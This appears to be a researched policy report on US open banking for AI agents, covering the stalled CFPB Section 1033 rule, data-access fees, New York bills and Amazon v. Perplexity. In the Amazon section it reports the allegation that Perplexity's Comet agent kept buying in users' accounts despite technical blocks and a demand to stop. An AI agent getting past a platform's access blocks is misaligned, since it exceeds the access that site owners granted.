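The CFPB can't currently enforce the rule. The Bank Policy Institute, the Kentucky Bankers Association and Forcht Bank led a lawsuit against it, according to Steptoe's *CFPB Publishes Advance Notice of Proposed Rulemaking*. On 29 October 2025 a federal court in Kentucky suspended the rule's deadlines and barred the bureau from enforcing the rule while the bureau reconsidered it, according to *Where Section 1033 Actually Stands* (2026), a guide from Bloom Credit, which sells data-sharing technology. The guide also says that the largest banks' deadline, 1 April 2026, passed without effect, and that an appeals court had paused the appeals two days earlier.

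On 6 August 2026 the CFPB sent a proposed replacement to the White House for review. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Sends New Section 1033 Open Banking Proposal to OIRA for Review* (2026) suggested the review might take only weeks, but it was still going on in October. The usual 90 days ran out in early November. Publication would open a public comment period, typically 60 days, so a final rule is unlikely before 2027. Berry's *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle* (2026) reported that experts predicted either banks or financial technology companies would then sue, depending on the fees the rule allows.

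Section 1033 is still law, but Congress made the right it grants "subject to rules prescribed by the Bureau", so it is unclear how much a customer can demand while no rule is enforceable. In practice, contracts between banks and aggregators largely determine which apps can connect.

New York could act sooner. Two bills introduced there in March 2026 would give customers a similar right, extend it to small businesses and ban fees for transferring data, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. They would also cover out-of-state banks that serve New Yorkers. Both were still in committee in October.

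### Who pays for the connection?

Banks say that secure data links are expensive to build and maintain, and that section 1033 doesn't prohibit them from recovering the cost. The CFPB was considering a compromise that would let banks charge after a certain number of free requests, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center* (2026).

Such a fee could cost AI agents the most. In a hypothetical example, a bank allows 30 free requests a month per customer and charges one cent for each additional one. A budgeting app that updates daily pays nothing. An agent that checks the balance every hour makes 720 requests in a 30-day month and owes $6.90, which could be a large share of what the customer pays for the assistant.

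The American Bankers Association wanted the CFPB to let the market set fees for data access and to end screen scraping by classifying it as an unfair, deceptive or abusive practice, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2025). Each request is reasonable alone, but together they would leave apps with one way to get the data and let the banks set its price.

The Consumer Federation of America (2025) warned that, without a lasting rule, private deals between banks and aggregators would undermine competition and prolong screen scraping. A bank that mainly wants customers to stop sharing passwords has a reason to keep the secure link cheap, because a high price encourages small apps to keep using passwords. But providing these links costs banks money, and the Congressional Research Service's *Access to Consumer Financial Data* notes that they may be relatively more expensive for smaller institutions.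 A fee that covers costs is therefore weak evidence of a commercial motive, and a much higher fee would be stronger evidence.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

In the leading court case on unwelcome agents, Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 because the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser was making purchases in users' Amazon accounts. Amazon alleged that Perplexity had continued despite technical blocks and a letter demanding that it stop, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*.

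Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law, which prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation. A 2016 ruling by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, supported its position. The court held in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* that a website can revoke a company's access even if users have willingly given that company their logins. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) noted that no court had yet applied this reasoning to AI agents.

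On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep its Comet agent out of users' Amazon accounts. According to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State, Federal Law* (2026), she found that users' permission was not enough when Amazon had refused access.

On 4 August the Ninth Circuit threw out that order. It held that when a user asks Comet to do something on Amazon, the user, not Perplexity, "accessed" Amazon's computers, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). The Ninth Circuit was the first federal appeals court to rule on the question, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The EFF, a digital rights group that had filed a brief in the case, agreed that users operate Comet.

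Amazon asked the court to reconsider, arguing that website owners could no longer set the terms on which agents enter their systems. MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026) reported that a software trade group supported the request, saying the decision left "profound uncertainty" about when an agent's operator is responsible for what the agent does. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that the court left its ruling in place on 10 September.

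The ruling makes it harder for a bank to use the anti-hacking law against an agent's maker, at least in the western states, but it doesn't require a bank to give the agent access. A bank can still block logins it recognises as automated. The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?* predicts that companies will rely more on their terms of service. Those terms bind the customer, so a bank could respond to a customer's use of an agent by restricting that customer's online access.

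Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) points out that the decision was also preliminary and limited to the facts before the court. Unlike Comet, Muse and ChatGPT's cloud browser don't run on the user's own computer, so a bank could argue that Meta or OpenAI, not the user, is connecting to its systems. A court might accept that distinction, and the agents that banks can detect most easily would then have the weakest legal protection.

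The reasoning could also hurt customers. A bank refusing a refund would probably argue that if the customer is the one who accesses the account, the customer also made the payment. The argument wouldn't settle a dispute under Regulation E, because the Ninth Circuit was interpreting a different law.

### What regulators think of the restrictions

Albu cited a person familiar with the discussions as saying that Wall Street executives had contacted the Federal Reserve about the rapid rise in customers using agents for financial transactions. The Fed declined to comment. Regulators had privately welcomed the banks' restrictions, Albu reported, and officials thought the law might need to be clearer about how customers authorise an agent and who is liable when something goes wrong.

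Private approval from unnamed officials helps the banks, but it isn't a legal ruling and may not cover everything they have done. The regulators who were examining banks' liability policies in early December could support keeping untested agents away from payments and still object to a bank telling customers they must bear every loss.

A proposed AI AGENT Act would give banks a clearer basis for deciding which agents to admit. According to the software vendor OvationCXM, the bill would have the FTC keep a public registry of approved agents and let platforms legally block any agent not on it. Banks would presumably find it harder to justify refusing a registered agent.
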